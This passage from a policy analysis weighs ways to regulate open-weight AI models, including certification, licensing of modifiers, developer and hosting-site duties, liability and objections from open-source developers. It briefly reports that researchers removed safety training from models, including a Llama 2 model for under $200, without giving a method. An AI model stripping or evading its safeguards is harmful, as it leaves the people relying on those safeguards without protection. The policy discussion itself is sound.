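One policy is to **certify the deployed system**. The EU's AI Act does roughly this for high-risk uses, and the provider often assesses its own system. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that regulation should focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls, not openness alone, and that professionals need open models for regulated work and sensitive data. Certifying the deployed system suits the hospital, which has a defined task and may want to keep patients' notes on its own computers.

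The main argument against relying on this policy alone is that dangerous users won't apply. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in July 2026 about proposals to ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. He argued that a ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

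Governments could instead **license modifiers**. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, suggests a similar approach, in which some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. A licence would apply before any harm occurred and give every modified copy a named holder. In the United States, however, licensing could conflict with free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway.

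Deciding who should need a licence is also a practical problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a licence required only above a compute threshold would miss people who remove safeguards. Without a threshold, the requirement would cover even students modifying models on their own graphics cards. Either version would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

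**Duties on the original developer** have the advantage of applying before release. Anthropic wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks, partly because nobody can withdraw weights after release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that leading companies regularly release open-weight versions of their models that have passed independent risk evaluations, in return for antitrust protection for cooperating on security.

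The technology writer Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objects that Anthropic's position would in effect ban everything that makes open models good. That seems too strong if only testing is required, since Thinking Machines ran such tests and released its models. It could be true if passing required safeguards that nobody can remove, because no current open-weight model could pass. Pre-release tests also can't show whether a later fine-tune gives safe advice about doses.

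*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues for **duties on hosting sites** because, although developers create harmful models, the sites that distribute them are mainly responsible for how easy they are to get. Rules are also easier to enforce against a few sites than against thousands of modifiers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues favour a milder approach in which sites provide support, such as automated checks and documentation templates.

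Automated testing could be affordable. If a short safety test took ten minutes on one processor, testing Hugging Face's three million models would take 500,000 processor-hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 processors. But short tests miss many changes in behaviour, and people can upload a banned model to another site. Hugging Face signed an open letter in July 2026 against "premature restrictions on open models", though the letter doesn't cover duties for sites that host models.

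The last option is to **rely on liability**, which requires no advance permission but makes those who cause harm pay for it. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which opposes restrictions on access, lists product liability for those who deploy modified models among its alternatives. Liability gives the hospital a strong reason to test its checker, but gives the uploader, an anonymous volunteer, almost none. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still treats responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

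These policies are compatible. The hospital's checker needs a finding about the deployed system, and no test of the base model can replace it. For the uploader's variant, duties on the original developer and the hosting site are more promising, because they don't depend on the uploader's cooperation.

### Objections from open-source developers

The July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Meta, NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI. It concedes that modified versions of open-weight models "are difficult to trace or reverse", but argues that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety because many independent researchers can find weaknesses and build defences. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few creates single points of failure.

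Anthropic agrees that open weights increase competition and customers' control, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei argues that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years to produce. Both sides could be right about different dangers, because defenders can often fix software within days of learning about a flaw but can't distribute a new vaccine that fast.

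Supporters of open models also object that closed models can be misused too. Nvidia made this point in a comment reported in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and researchers have removed safeguards from closed models through companies' own fine-tuning services. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues, however, that removing safeguards is far cheaper and irreversible once weights are public. It cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

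Another objection is that restrictions are premature. A US government report concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it also recommended building the capacity to monitor models and respond as they became more capable. Models have improved a great deal in the two years since.

Certification could also favour large companies. Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling. A volunteer who fine-tunes models at weekends could not arrange such tests. Masnick notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it has less to lose from strict rules on them. Anthropic replies that it does not want protection from competition, and supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from the tests.

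That exemption would help small developers who train modest models of their own, but it might not help a volunteer who fine-tunes a very capable one. Regulators could spare the volunteer by accepting the original developer's tests for most fine-tunes and requiring new evidence when somebody uses the model for a safety-critical purpose. A hospital that adopted a volunteer's model would then have to produce that evidence or pay someone else to do it.
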